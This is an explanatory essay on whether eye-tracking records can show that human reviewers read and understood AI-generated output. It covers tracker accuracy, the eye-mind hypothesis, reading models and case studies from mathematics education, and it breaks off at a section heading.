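# Eye tracking as evidence that human reviewers have read and understood AI outputs

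## What eye trackers record and what approving AI output requires

Eye tracking measures where people look and for how long. Psychologists have recorded eye movements for more than a century. Early instruments needed experts to run them, but Nyström, Hooge and colleagues (2025) remark in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* that a research assistant can now collect good data after a five-minute introduction. Researchers use the recordings to study how people read, search, choose and learn subjects such as mathematics. Organisations often ask an employee to sign off what an AI system has written, but a click on "approve" records the decision without showing whether the employee read the text. A newer question is whether eye-tracking recordings could show that the employee had read and understood it.

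Suppose clause 14 of a forty-page supply contract lets either party end the agreement on 90 days' notice. An AI system writes a one-page summary for the purchasing department that gives the notice period as 30 days. An employee reads the summary, finds it clear and approves it. Months later, the company wants to change supplier, gives 30 days' notice and has to pay for another 60 days.

Nothing in the summary looks wrong. Thirty days is an ordinary notice period, the sentence is grammatical, and a spelling checker won't flag it. An error like this, which no automatic check or visible failure reveals, is a silent defect. The reviewer could read every word of the summary twice without finding it, because catching it requires comparing the summary with clause 14 of the contract, either by looking at the clause or by remembering it. A gaze record that covers only the summary, even a complete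 one, therefore cannot show whether anyone checked the notice period.

### How a video eye tracker works

Some older methods put a contact lens on the eye or measured the electrical activity that eye movements produce. Nearly all current trackers film the eye instead. A lamp near the camera shines infrared light, which people cannot see, at the face. *RELAY*, a study that tested a tracker on an artificial eye, explains that in the usual arrangement the pupil appears in the picture as a dark disc, because most of the light that enters it stays inside the eye, and that the cornea, the eye's curved front surface, reflects a small bright spot.

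Hooge, Hessels and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracker calibration*, describe how that picture becomes a position on a screen. Software finds the centres of the pupil and the bright spot. When the eye turns, the offset between the two centres changes, and a set of equations converts the offset into screen coordinates. The equations contain quantities that differ from person to person. The tracker gets these from a calibration, in which the person looks at a series of markers, commonly between one and thirteen, whose positions the software knows.

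A tracker cannot determine exactly where someone is looking from the eye alone. The pupil points in a slightly different direction from the person's gaze, the difference varies between people, and, as Nyström and colleagues point out, no physical feature of the eye marks the exact line of gaze. Some trackers work without individual calibration, but they can be far off for a given person; one test of such a device on 367 people found an average error of 4 degrees. Calibration also requires the person's cooperation, because looking beside the markers makes the entire recording wrong.

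After calibrating, the operator usually shows more markers and measures how far the reported gaze falls from them. The average distance is the tracker's accuracy. Researchers give it in degrees of visual angle, the angle an object takes up at the eye, because the same angular error covers more of the screen the farther away a person sits. An object of width *s* at distance *d* takes up an angle θ, where *s* = 2*d* tan(θ/2). At 60 cm from the screen, one degree covers about 1.05 cm.

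The manufacturers of the 15 trackers that Hooge and colleagues compared gave accuracies between 0.3 and 0.75 degrees, which laboratories do not always reach. When people are free to move their heads, the typical error in laboratory work is 0.5 to 1 degree, or half a centimetre to a centimetre on the screen. Webcams are less accurate. Lines of single-spaced text are often about half a centimetre apart, so a tracker that is working properly can still place the reviewer's gaze on the line above or below the one that gives the notice period.

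Changes in pupil size make this worse. When the pupil widens or narrows, its centre shifts slightly, and the tracker records a gaze movement although the eye has not turned. In the same calibration study, three experienced participants, all authors of the paper, looked back at one target 80 times over about four minutes. One participant's pupil shrank from roughly 5.5 to 3.5 mm with no change in the lighting, and each millimetre moved that person's recorded gaze vertically by close to one degree. By that rough estimate, the record could drift by two degrees, or about four lines of text, while the person kept looking back at the same spot. Correcting for pupil size made the area of scatter in the recorded positions 22 to 50 per cent smaller. Three people is a very small sample, but the mechanism is general, and a reviewer who switches between a white page and a dark window will trigger it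 repeatedly.

A chin rest reduces some of these errors, but few people would review contracts in one. The realistic device for a desk is a tracker below the screen that allows limited head movement. Inglis and Alcock used this kind of set-up in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* to record students and mathematicians judging whether purported proofs were valid. Participants sat about 60 cm from a 17-inch monitor with infrared cameras concealed beneath it, and calibrated the tracker on nine markers. Its typical accuracy was 0.5 degrees.

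### From raw gaze to fixations and dwell time

The tracker produces a long table of times and screen coordinates. Inglis and Alcock's tracker took 60 readings a second, or one about every 17 milliseconds. Software then sorts the readings into fixations and saccades. A fixation is a short period, usually a fifth to half a second, in which the eye stays nearly still, and the software marks one where consecutive readings lie close together. A saccade is the fast jump between two fixations. People take in visual information during fixations and practically none during saccades, so most analyses of reading begin with the fixations.

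At 60 readings a second, a tracker takes 15 readings during a fixation of a quarter of a second. Research on saccades needs a much faster device, but Nyström and colleagues consider 30 readings a second enough for determining only which object a person looked at. Fixations normally last longer than a tenth of a second, so even at 30 readings a second a tracker normally takes at least three readings of each one.

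The sorting depends on rules about how close together the readings must lie and for how long, and those rules are not fully settled. *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* (Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers and found that they defined both terms in a wide variety of ways, with no apparent relation to their background or experience. Two programs can count different numbers of fixations in the same recording, so anyone told that a reviewer "made 212 fixations" would need to know which rule produced the figure.

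To connect fixations with content, the analyst marks out areas of interest on the screen or page, such as a line or figure, and measures gaze within each. Dwell time is the total time a person spends fixating within one area. Three fixations of 210, 260 and 180 milliseconds on clause 14 add up to a dwell time of 650 milliseconds. Coverage is the share of the areas in a text that received at least a set amount of gaze. If the analyst sets the minimum at 200 milliseconds and 19 of the summary's 20 lines reach it, coverage is 95 per cent. The reviewer who let the 30 days through might well have that coverage of the summary but a dwell time of zero on clause 14, and the dwell time is more informative than the coverage.

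Scrolling and tracker accuracy limit how finely anyone can draw these areas. As the page scrolls, the same point on the screen belongs to different text, so the gaze data are useless without a log of where the text was at each moment. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) cites a recommended minimum size of 1 to 1.5 degrees for an area of interest, even with an accurate tracker. At a viewing distance of 60 cm, that is two or three lines of single-spaced text. Reading researchers avoid the problem by showing single lines or spacing lines far apart, but contracts aren't normally laid out that way. In ordinary type, a recording can support the statement that the reviewer looked at clause 14, but hardly the statement that they looked at the word "ninety".

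### Five steps from display to judgement

Between the AI system's output and a sound approval lie five steps. In the contract example they are these:

- Display: the screen showed the summary's line about the notice period, and it showed clause 14.
- Fixation: the reviewer's eyes rested on both.
- Noticing: the reviewer became aware that one text has 30 and the other 90.
- Understanding: the reviewer grasped that both numbers refer to the notice a party must give to end the agreement.
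- Judgement: the reviewer concluded, correctly, that the summary is wrong and should not go out as it stands.

The eye tracker measures only fixation. The document viewer can record what was displayed by logging the pages it opened and how far down the reviewer scrolled. Noticing, understanding and judgement take place in the reviewer, so an observer has to infer them from what the reviewer says, does or corrects, or, if the inference is valid, from the pattern of the gaze.

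Hooge and colleagues say that an eye tracker can establish where someone looked but not what they saw. In search experiments, people sometimes fixate the object they are looking for, carry on searching, and come back to it later. But if a person never looks near an item, and the item is too far from the point of gaze to be recognisable, Hooge and colleagues say one can conclude that the person did not consciously notice it.

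That conclusion needs some care with a contract. People can recognise a large, isolated object without looking straight at it, but print is harder because neighbouring letters interfere with recognition away from the centre of gaze, an effect called crowding. A reviewer therefore has to look at or very near clause 14 to read it. But the reviewer may have negotiated the contract and know the notice period by heart, or have a paper copy on the desk. A dwell time of zero shows that the reviewer did not check the clause on that screen in that session, which is usually what one wants to know.

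A reviewer can easily notice a figure but misunderstand what it governs. Suppose clause 9 of the same contract gives the buyer 30 days to pay an invoice. A reviewer checking the notice period in the contract sees "30 days" in clause 9 and returns to the summary satisfied, having mistaken the payment period for the notice period. The gaze record would suggest a careful check, with a trip from the summary to the contract, a long dwell on a matching figure and a trip back. In their work on proofs, Inglis and Alcock state the general limitation that the location of a fixation gives a good indication of what people attended to, but no information about why they attended to it or whether they processed it successfully.

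Judgement requires comparing the two texts and then deciding whether to approve the summary. A reviewer may understand both texts, notice that they contradict each other, and still approve the summary because they think the AI system probably had a later amendment that shortened the period.

### Human oversight and automation bias

Approving the summary is a small instance of human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and can notice errors and correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a fuller definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, based on an interdisciplinary seminar. They describe oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that an organisation has to assign and train people for it. It aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional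 judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The framework assesses oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

This standard is demanding and has little to do with reading as such. A reviewer who skipped most of the summary but went straight to clause 14 and corrected the number has prevented harm, which a reviewer who read every line and approved the incorrect figure of 30 days has not done.

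Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection, which the contract calls for, means identifying inadequate output and deciding whether to override it. It depends on how detectable the error is, how capable the reviewer is of identifying it and how well the available remedies work. Synergy requires people to intervene on wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. A reviewer who rejected every summary would catch the 30-day error but would fail badly at synergy, because they would also reject the sound summaries.

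The framework sets three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. These correspond fairly closely to display, noticing and understanding. Fixation is not a separate condition and matters only as a route to detection. Intervention also requires, among other things, the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a remedy that is practicable at the time. The purchasing employee who spots the error needs some option besides "approve", and enough time to use it. According to the framework, the presence of a human overseer can create an illusion of control when such conditions are missing.

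A known weakness of human review is that people may be unwilling to check. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a technology's output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as an AI system's when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Finding one clause in forty pages takes that kind of extra effort.

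### Four views of what gaze can contribute

Researchers disagree about how far a record of fixations can serve as evidence of the steps that follow. Some accept the eye-mind hypothesis, which assumes that gaze follows thought, so people are largely processing what they fixate on. Others hold that the same eye movements can accompany different thoughts, so analysts must work out what the movements mean for each kind of task. A third group records gaze while people work with AI output, some of it misleading, to find out who is misled and who checks. *GazeCopilot* (2025) cites studies of students that do this. A fourth approach judges people by outcomes. Under the traditional measure that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes, anyone who follows incorrect AI advice has over-relied on it, regardless of where they looked first.

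## The case that gaze follows thought

The view that people are largely processing what they fixate on grew out of a problem with response times. If someone takes 2.4 seconds to decide whether a sentence matches a picture, the total doesn't show how much of that time went on reading the sentence and how much on checking the picture. *The role of eye-fixation research in cognitive psychology* (Just and Carpenter, 1976) proposed using eye movements to divide up the time. The mental operations of interest took roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds each, about as long as a fixation, so a record of fixations might show the sequence of steps.

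Eye tracking can be evidence of reading and understanding only if the eyes stay on whatever the mind is working on. Just and Carpenter, psychologists at Carnegie-Mellon University, assumed that "the eye fixates the referent of the symbol currently being processed", where the referent is the thing the symbol stands for. If a person works through several symbols in order, their eyes should visit the referents in the same order and stay on each for a time roughly proportional to the work it needs. Just and Carpenter qualified the assumption with "under certain circumstances", which many later users dropped.

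### Tasks in which gaze tracked the steps

In one of their experiments, people read a sentence such as "The plus is not North" and judged whether it was true of a picture. The computer displayed either the sentence or the picture, depending on where the person was looking, so nobody could see both at once. People took about 350 milliseconds longer for negative sentences than for affirmative ones, but they looked at the sentence for only 57 milliseconds longer. They spent the other 293 milliseconds comparing it with the picture. Someone who checks an AI system's summary against a contract also has to read a claim and compare it with something else.

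Another experiment used pictures of coloured dots. "Hardly any of the dots are red" and "A small proportion of the dots are red" are true of the same pictures. Just and Carpenter had reason to think that people store the first sentence as a denial, roughly "it is false that most of the dots are red". They predicted that people would look at the larger group of dots after reading the first sentence and at the smaller group after reading the second. People did so, even when they were unaware of the difference between the sentences or of their own eye movements. This may be the most persuasive of the early results, because the picture is the same and only the meaning of the sentence differs.

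Just and Carpenter also tracked people's eyes as they decided whether two drawings at different angles showed the same object. Participants looked back and forth between matching parts of the drawings. For each additional 50 degrees of difference in angle, they switched between the drawings one more time and took about 800 milliseconds longer to answer. Just and Carpenter concluded that people were turning the object in their heads in steps of about 50 degrees and checking the result after each step.

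That conclusion is an inference from a regular pattern. In slower tasks people can also say what they are doing, so psychologists can compare their reports with their gaze. Just and Carpenter cite work on a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. A solver who talked aloud tended to look at the letter whose value they were working out or trying to remember. Speech and gaze matched over stretches of up to five seconds, each containing many fixations, but not at the level of single fixations.

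In all these tasks, everything the person needs is on the screen, and the experimenter already has a good idea of what the steps must be. Just and Carpenter were more cautious about reading, because people read differently for different purposes. One of their examples is a legal contract, which a person reads one way to find typing errors and another way to check the detailed terms. By their reasoning, anyone interpreting the purchasing employee's gaze would first need to know what task the company had set.

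### The 1980 theory of reading

Four years later the two psychologists published a much less guarded theory of reading, which rests on two assumptions. The eye-mind assumption is that the reader's gaze "remains fixated on a word as long as the word is being processed", in the original wording quoted in *SEAM* (Rabe, Paape and colleagues, 2023). The immediacy assumption is that readers interpret each word as far as they can as soon as they meet it. *Paradigms and Processes in Reading Comprehension* (Just, Carpenter and Woolley, 1982) illustrates this with a sentence that begins "The old train the young". A person who has heard only the first three words has already picked meanings for "old" and "train", and will probably have to change both.

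Either assumption can fail without the other, though people often treat them as one. A reader might interpret each word without delay but still be doing so after their eyes have moved to the next word, which would violate only the eye-mind assumption. Or a reader might keep looking at each word while working on it but wait until the end of the sentence to choose between two meanings, which would violate only the immediacy assumption. Both assumptions must hold for an analyst to infer from a long look at a word that the reader was interpreting that word at that moment.

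It also matters what counts as processing. Soliman (2019), in *The conception of comprehension in two eye movement tracking models*, lists five stages in the 1980 theory. The reader encodes the written word, finds its meaning, works out its role (who did what to whom), connects the clause with what came before, and resolves anything still unsettled when the sentence ends. None of these stages involves checking whether the sentence is true, so even if the theory were entirely right, a long look at the summary's notice period would be evidence that the reviewer had understood it, but not that they had checked it.

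*Real Reading Behavior*, by Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, describes the experiment behind the theory. Fourteen undergraduates read 15 passages of about 140 words each, including one explaining flywheels, from the science and technology pages of *Newsweek* and *Time*. The researchers told them to read normally but not to reread. For each word, they measured gaze duration, the total time the eyes stayed on the word before leaving. The students only glanced at some words and looked at others for a second or two.

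The researchers then used multiple regression, which estimates how much each of several properties contributes to an outcome, to predict gaze duration from the properties of the words. *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes* (Kliegl, Olson and Davidson, 1982) reports that each additional syllable added 52 milliseconds and each step on a logarithmic scale of rarity added 53. Readers should therefore look at a three-syllable word for 157 milliseconds longer (2 × 52 + 53) than at a one-syllable word that is one step more common, other things being equal. Readers also spent longer on topics and definitions than on less important parts of the text. With 17 such predictors, the model accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in average gaze duration from word to word.

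An experiment without an eye tracker gave some support. Just and colleagues hid the same kind of text behind dashes and had ten undergraduates press a button to reveal each word, which also hid the previous one. The time between presses correlated at 0.57 with the gaze durations from the earlier experiment, and readers slowed down at much the same kinds of words, such as long words and the ends of sentences. The researchers also looked for spill-over, where a difficult word slows reading of the next. They found very little in the gaze data, which is about as close as reading research came to showing that gaze keeps pace with thought. The length and frequency of one word accounted for 0.4 per cent of the variation in gaze on the next, compared with 23.8 per cent for the next word's own length and frequency.

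### What skipped words did to the model

Kliegl and colleagues objected mainly that the figure of 72 per cent describes averages over 14 people, and that the fit for individual readers was much worse. The average correlation between predicted and actual gaze durations for a single reader was 0.60, which corresponds to roughly 36 per cent of the variation. The lower figure is the relevant one for judging whether a particular employee read a particular summary, because that involves one reader and usually one reading.

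The other objection is that the analysis gave each word readers skipped a processing time of zero. In the Carnegie-Mellon data, readers fixated on 83 per cent of the content words but only 39 per cent of the function words, such as "the" and "of". Many of the skipped words are short and common, so the zeros made length and rarity look like better predictors of thinking time than they were.

To see how much this mattered, Kliegl and colleagues recorded six people reading the first 1,214 words of Albert Camus's novel *The Plague* and fitted a similar but simpler model. The version that measured word length in letters accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in average gaze duration. When they left out words that a reader had not fixated, the figure dropped to 16 per cent, and for words fixated exactly once it was 5 per cent. Most of the model's success came from predicting whether and how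 often readers fixated a word, and very little from predicting how long a single fixation lasted.

The number of fixations on a word depends partly on the mechanics of vision. If the eyes land near one end of a long word, the letters at the other end are hard to make out and a second fixation becomes more likely. Kliegl built a simulation that scattered fixations over a text more or less at random, using realistic saccade lengths but no understanding of the text. Long words still attracted more gaze, so a fairly strong correlation between word length and gaze duration can arise without comprehension. The correlation was 0.47 when averaging over two simulated readings and 0.77 when averaging over eight.

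Readers still looked longer at rarer words after Kliegl and colleagues accounted for word length, though rarity then explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. Readers also skip "the" more often than they skip three-letter verbs. They must pick up something about the next word before deciding whether to look at it, so a short word they skip isn't necessarily unread.

### Models that let the eyes move on early

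According to Rabe and colleagues, readers move from one word to the next in only about half of fixations. In the others, the reader skips a word, looks at the same word again or makes a regression, which is a movement back to earlier text. The 1980 experiment discouraged regressions by telling people not to reread.

Readers cannot process sentences strictly word by word. *SEAM* gives the example "The robber that the policeman in the patrol car chased escaped." On reaching "escaped", the reader has to recover the robber from memory to know who got away. If gaze always followed thought, the eyes would jump back to "robber" at this point. In experiments with sentences of this kind, readers go back in only a minority of cases, so they are usually looking at one word while retrieving another.

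Researchers have since built mathematical models of how the eyes and the mind are connected in reading. In E-Z Reader, one of the best known, an early stage in recognising a word triggers preparation for the next saccade, so the eyes can leave the word before the reader has finished processing it. In SWIFT, its main rival among these models, readers process several words around the point of gaze at once, but process those farther from that point more slowly. Both models can account for word skipping and explain much about when and where the eyes move, but neither assumes that readers process only the word they are fixating.

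In their original forms these models dealt mostly with single words. SEAM, the model that gives Rabe and colleagues' paper its title, joins SWIFT to a theory of sentence memory that Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth published in 2005. (Other attempts to add sentence structure include Über-Reader and a simplified relative of E-Z Reader called EMMA.) In the Lewis and Vasishth theory, the time *t* that a reader needs to retrieve an earlier phrase depends on how active the phrase is in memory:

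*t* = *F* × e^(−*A*)

Here *A* is the phrase's activation and *F* is a constant that sets the scale. Activation falls over time and when other phrases in memory resemble the one the reader needs. For each feature that the verb requires, such as being a noun, the theory subtracts the logarithm of the number of phrases that have it. If the robber is the only candidate, the theory subtracts log 1, which is zero. If the policeman, mentioned several words earlier, fits as well, it subtracts log 2. Because activation is in the exponent, the retrieval time then doubles, other things being equal, and the reader slows down at "escaped".

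Rabe and colleagues fitted SEAM to an eye-tracking experiment on this kind of interference, and it reproduced the main patterns in the eye movements. They call it a proof of concept that still needs testing against a wider set of data. In this model, a long look at a word can be a sign of difficulty with something else. A reviewer whose eyes rest on "30 days" may be having trouble with the phrase itself or trying to remember what clause 14 said, and the dwell time could be the same in either case.

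Later work also showed that spill-over is a regular feature of reading, more common than one would expect from the 0.4 per cent figure. Just and Carpenter had seen a little of it themselves. When readers had to connect "killer" with an earlier mention of a murder, they looked longer at the word that allowed the inference and slightly longer at the next word. Spill-over may be less of a problem in other tasks. When people searched rows of small rings for a complete circle, they looked longer at difficult clusters but not at the cluster that followed.

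Only a looser version of the eye-mind assumption still holds. Difficult text usually slows the eyes somewhere near the difficulty, but an analyst can't tell from each fixation what the reader was thinking at that moment.

### How mathematics education adopted the assumption

The looser claim looks promising in mathematics. A fraction or an equation has few parts, each with a definite function, and different ways of solving a problem often require different parts in a different order. Researchers were recording eye movements over mathematical texts as early as 1921. By the end of 2018 they had published at least 161 eye-tracking studies on mathematical thinking and learning, 61 per cent of them in 2014 or later. More than half of the 161 concerned numbers and arithmetic, 14 per cent geometry, 13 per cent mathematical reading and word problems, and 9 per cent reasoning and proof.

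About 60 per cent of these studies interpreted eye movements in line with the eye-mind assumption, usually in a broader form than the 1980 original, which was about words. In mathematics education it became something like a general rule that people think about what they look at. A quarter of the studies went further and inferred solution strategies from the pattern of movements. Most were small, averaging about 29 participants per experiment, and nearly 60 per cent tested university or college students, though much of the field is about schoolchildren.

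Roughly three-quarters of the studies also collected other data, such as accuracy, response times or interviews, but only half of those analysed it together with the gaze. That leaves a majority in which no other data bore directly on what the eye movements meant. Some of the mappings were well founded all the same, and two of them show what a good case looks like. (In geometry, people's own reports of their attention often departed from their gaze.)

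### Fractions: two numerators or two whole numbers

How hard it is to tell which of two fractions is larger depends on the pair. For 3/7 and 5/7, the denominators match, so comparing 3 with 5 is enough. For 4/9 and 4/11, the numerators match, so the fraction with the smaller denominator is larger. Ischebeck, Weilharter and Körner (2016), in *Eye movements reflect and shape strategies in fraction comparison*, call these strategies component-based, because the person compares numerators or denominators separately, and note that their usefulness depends on the pair.

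Comparing numerators and denominators separately doesn't settle a pair like 31/71 and 13/23. The first fraction has the larger numerator, which favours it, but also the larger denominator, which counts against it. It helps to judge each fraction as a whole, which researchers call a holistic strategy. Half of 71 is 35.5, so 31/71 is a little under one half. Half of 23 is 11.5, so 13/23 is a little over one half and must be larger.

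The two strategies should produce different eye movements. A person comparing components has reason to look back and forth between the two numerators or the two denominators, while a person judging whole fractions has reason to look up and down within one fraction and then the other. The analyst draws an area of interest around each of the four numbers, counts the movements between them and sees which kind is more common.

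Mathematically skilled adults behave much as this reasoning predicts, even with difficult fractions. Their gaze suggests component strategies when the two fractions share a numerator or denominator, and holistic strategies when the fractions share neither. Evidence besides gaze supports this interpretation. The researchers could work out in advance from the arithmetic which strategy would be efficient for each pair, so they had a prediction that could have turned out wrong. They also recorded response times as a separate measure of how people handled the different pairs.

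The mapping from gaze to strategy still has limits. People have to look at two denominators to know that they match, so even someone who then compares only the numerators will have spent some time looking at the denominators. Eye movements within each fraction also fit several calculations, such as comparing each fraction with one half, as above, or estimating a decimal. Gaze therefore identifies a family of strategies but not the specific calculation. Ischebeck and colleagues' title also suggests that eye movements help shape a strategy as well as reveal it.

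Checking the notice period similarly involves two numbers in known places. Eye movements between the 30 in the summary and the 90 in clause 14 would be decent evidence that the reviewer compared them, for the same reason that eye movements between two numerators are. The evidence would be weaker if the analyst did not know in advance which clause mattered.

### Word problems: keywords or a model of the situation

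Word problems are closer to ordinary reading. Suppose a box of paper costs 6 euros at Adler's, which is 2 euros less than at Berg's, and the question is how much five boxes cost at Berg's. Someone who picks out only the numbers and the word "less" may subtract and get (6 − 2) × 5 = 20 euros. But Adler's is the cheaper shop, so a box costs 8 euros at Berg's and the answer is 40 euros.

Hegarty and colleagues (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, proposed that unsuccessful solvers use "direct translation", building a plan from numbers and keywords, while successful solvers first construct a model of the situation, for example one shop that is cheaper than another, and plan from that.

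Almost everyone reads the whole problem once, so the first reading does little to separate the two groups. Rereading is more informative. A direct translator has most reason to return to "6", "2", "less" and "five", while someone building a model also needs the names of the shops, to keep track of which is cheaper. An analyst can therefore count returns to each kind of word. Hegarty and colleagues grouped people by whether they solved problems successfully, independently of the gaze data, so a difference in rereading could not simply be a product of how the analyst had sorted the eye movements.

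More recent work compared gaze with the difficulty of whole problems, using demanding items from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds. In a group of 17 adults, harder items were associated with slower reading, more saccades and more regressions, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.86. In a second experiment with 42 undergraduates, difficulty was more strongly associated with saccades and regressions among the weaker students. These correlations are high, but the groups were small, and a problem's difficulty is much less specific than the strategy someone uses to solve it.

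The same adults made shorter fixations on the harder problems. Anyone who measured thought by fixation length would have concluded that they were thinking less on those problems.

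## The case that gaze has to be interpreted task by task

How closely gaze follows thought depends on the task. When people make tea, nearly every fixation serves the next action: they look at the tap to fill the kettle and at the spout to pour. The link is less regular in mathematics, as the shorter fixations on harder word problems suggest. Some researchers in mathematics education therefore hold that gaze carries information about thinking, but that no general rule converts one into the other. They call the relation "not bijective", meaning that eye movements and thoughts don't match one to one. On this view, analysts would have to work out what eye movements mean separately for geometry, for graphs and, by extension, for checking an AI summary against a contract.

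### One student and a hexagon

Much of the argument rests on a close study of one 18-year-old, whom the researchers called David. He belonged to a club at Örebro University in Sweden for pupils interested in mathematics. The researchers gave him a regular hexagon and asked him for more than one proof of the size of an angle in it.

Hexagons suit this kind of task because students can reach an answer in several ways. Each corner of a regular hexagon measures 120 degrees. A line joining two corners, skipping the one between them, cuts off a triangle with angles of 120, 30 and 30 degrees. This leaves a right angle at each end of the line (120 − 30 = 90). A student who looks from one end of the line to the other could be thinking about the equal angles, the right angles or the line itself.

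David wore glasses that filmed the scene in front of him and recorded where he was looking. Under ideal conditions these glasses are accurate to 0.6 degrees, but the average error in the study was 1.5 degrees, or about 1.6 cm on a sheet 60 cm away. That may be accurate enough to tell one corner of a large figure from another.

David worked for seventeen and a half minutes. At the club's next session he took part in a stimulated recall interview, in which people watch a recording of their own gaze and say what they were thinking. A green dot marked his gaze in the video, which he and the interviewer could pause or rewind. The interview took 76 minutes, more than four times as long as the work. The researchers then compared his eye movements with his explanations and judged in each case whether he had been thinking about what he was looking at.

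### Five thoughts behind one eye movement

When David's eyes rested on a corner or a line, he usually reported thinking about it. But knowing what he was attending to was not enough to tell what he was doing. When he fixated on a corner, he was sometimes adding up the angles around it, sometimes noticing a mistake, and once dropping one approach and starting another.

The clearest example is a movement back and forth between two corners, which David explained in five different ways:

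- He was double-checking that two angles were symmetrical.
- He knew that two angles were equal and was wondering how to use that to find their size.
- He was imagining a line that was not in the drawing.
- He was comparing the areas on either side of an imagined line, using peripheral vision.
- He was following the sides of a right-angled triangle and considering whether it would help.

Some of these thoughts belong to different stages of a solution. A person wonders how to use a fact before having an idea, and double-checks after having one. Similarly, a purchasing employee whose eyes go back and forth between "30 days" in the summary and "90 days" in clause 14 might be looking for a contradiction, or might already have found one and be deciding which document to trust.

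### Thoughts that were somewhere else

At other times David was not looking at what he was thinking about. He fixated on one point in the diagram while working out why an earlier, unrelated calculation had failed. Several times he looked up and to the left, often off the sheet, while he planned his next step, tried to remember a procedure or calculated in his head. He said looking at an empty area kept the drawing from distracting him.

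Emotion had a different effect. Twice, David said he was "panicking a little bit" after noticing a mistake or finding that his calculations did not work out. His eyes darted about without settling on anything meaningful, and the tracker lost his gaze more often, as it also did when he was excited about a new idea. The researchers did not establish why the tracker lost his gaze, but wider pupils and more frequent blinking are possible causes. If the effect is general, gaze data from someone reviewing a contract under time pressure could be least reliable at the most important points in the review.

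In an intermediate case, David looked at only one half of a triangle while thinking about the whole of it, because he knew it was symmetrical.

The recording was still useful because it captured ideas that David considered and dropped without writing or pointing at anything. Once, his eyes traced a line 20 seconds before he gestured towards it and 30 seconds before he drew it. Even looking away was informative, because for David it meant that he was thinking, though it didn't show what he was thinking about.

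### How good the evidence is

The researchers chose David partly because he explained himself well, found several solutions and produced unusually clean gaze data. Other students might show different patterns or be unable to say what they were thinking.

The delay is a more serious problem. The club met every two weeks, and after about three days people become more likely to react to the recording and invent a plausible account than to remember what they thought. The researchers believed David's memory was accurate. He mostly described his work in the present tense, and four times he admitted that he didn't remember or wasn't sure. This is somewhat reassuring, but people can speak fluently and admit gaps in their memory while still being wrong about the rest.

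The recording also acts as a prompt. Someone asked to explain a dot resting on a corner will naturally talk about the corner. This biases the interview towards agreement between gaze and thought, so it weakens the finding that David was mostly thinking about what he looked at. The exceptions he reported are harder to attribute to this bias, because seeing a dot on a corner would not prompt him to say he was doing an unrelated calculation. He may have made up some of his five explanations for the movement between corners, but if even two are genuine, the movement has more than one meaning.

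The researchers answer the complaint about their sample size by saying that they were offering a proof by counterexample. One clear exception refutes the claim that people always think about what they fixate on, so a second student would add nothing. In the same way, the number 2 is enough to show that not all primes are odd.

That reply works against the strict version of the eye-mind hypothesis, which few people would defend now. It also needs the exception to be genuine, which here depends on David's memory, whereas anyone can check that 2 is prime. Even a genuine counterexample doesn't show how often gaze records mislead. A company that wants to rely on them needs to know whether this happens once in a hundred reviews or once in three, and a study of one person can't establish that rate.

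### Graphs, and what they stand for

In a later study, *What can eye movements tell about students' interpretations of contextual graphs*, Thomaneck, Vollstedt and Schindler (2022) shortened the delay to about 30 minutes. They recorded two German university students: Gerrit, 21, who was studying engineering and management, and Elias, 28, who was training to teach German and history and had no particular interest in mathematics. The students worked with graphs of a racing car's speed, a roller coaster's speed and the water level in a vessel as it filled.

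Students did five tasks for each graph. In the easiest, they read a single value, such as the speed at a given point on the track. In harder ones, they worked out how the speed changed over a stretch, and in the last they chose which of several pictures, for example of race tracks, matched the graph. The glasses had an average error of 1.1 degrees, or 1.15 cm on the screen. The researchers spaced the parts of each task well apart and drew no conclusions where they could not tell what a student was looking at.

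As in David's case, gaze and reported thought usually matched. Some patterns had only one explanation, though with only two participants, others may not have come up. A look at an axis label meant the student was taking in what the axis measured. Rapid, scattered eye movements meant he was unsettled, as when Elias spent 14 seconds convinced he had missed something.

Other gaze patterns had several possible meanings, and the number grew with the difficulty of the task. Students looked from one axis to the curve and then to the other axis both when reading off a value and when checking one they had already found. When they followed the curve with their eyes, they might have been memorising its shape or picturing the car. Looking back and forth between the graph and a picture occurred during at least five activities, including spotting a match, spotting a mismatch and ruling the picture out.

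Thomaneck and colleagues attribute part of this ambiguity to the graphs' representing situations. Gerrit looked at the right part of the graph, a dip in the curve, but was thinking about a driver braking for a bend. Contracts also describe situations outside the text, so a reviewer looking at "30 days" may be thinking about the words or about how long it would take to find another supplier.

Gerrit also fixated several times on an empty spot just above a low point of the curve or just below a peak, and the measurement error was too small to explain this. He said he had been looking at the peaks. He had seen them with peripheral vision, which an eye tracker doesn't record.

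Knowing what stage of a task a person has reached removes some of the ambiguity in their gaze. The students tended to get an overview first, then work out an answer, then check it, so looking from axis to curve to axis probably meant they were reading a value if it happened early and checking one if it happened later. A reviewer's shift of gaze to clause 14 could likewise mean something different during a first reading of the summary than after a long pause over the approval button.

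This study does not fully confirm the first one because the two share an author and a method, and the shorter delay does not solve the problem of prompting. When Elias looked for five seconds at a point slightly above the 40 km/h line, the interviewer asked why he was looking there for so long. He said that the curve didn't quite meet the line and that he was wondering whether he had made a mistake. His answer is believable, but the interviewer had already suggested to him that the long look needed a reason.

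### Searching memory

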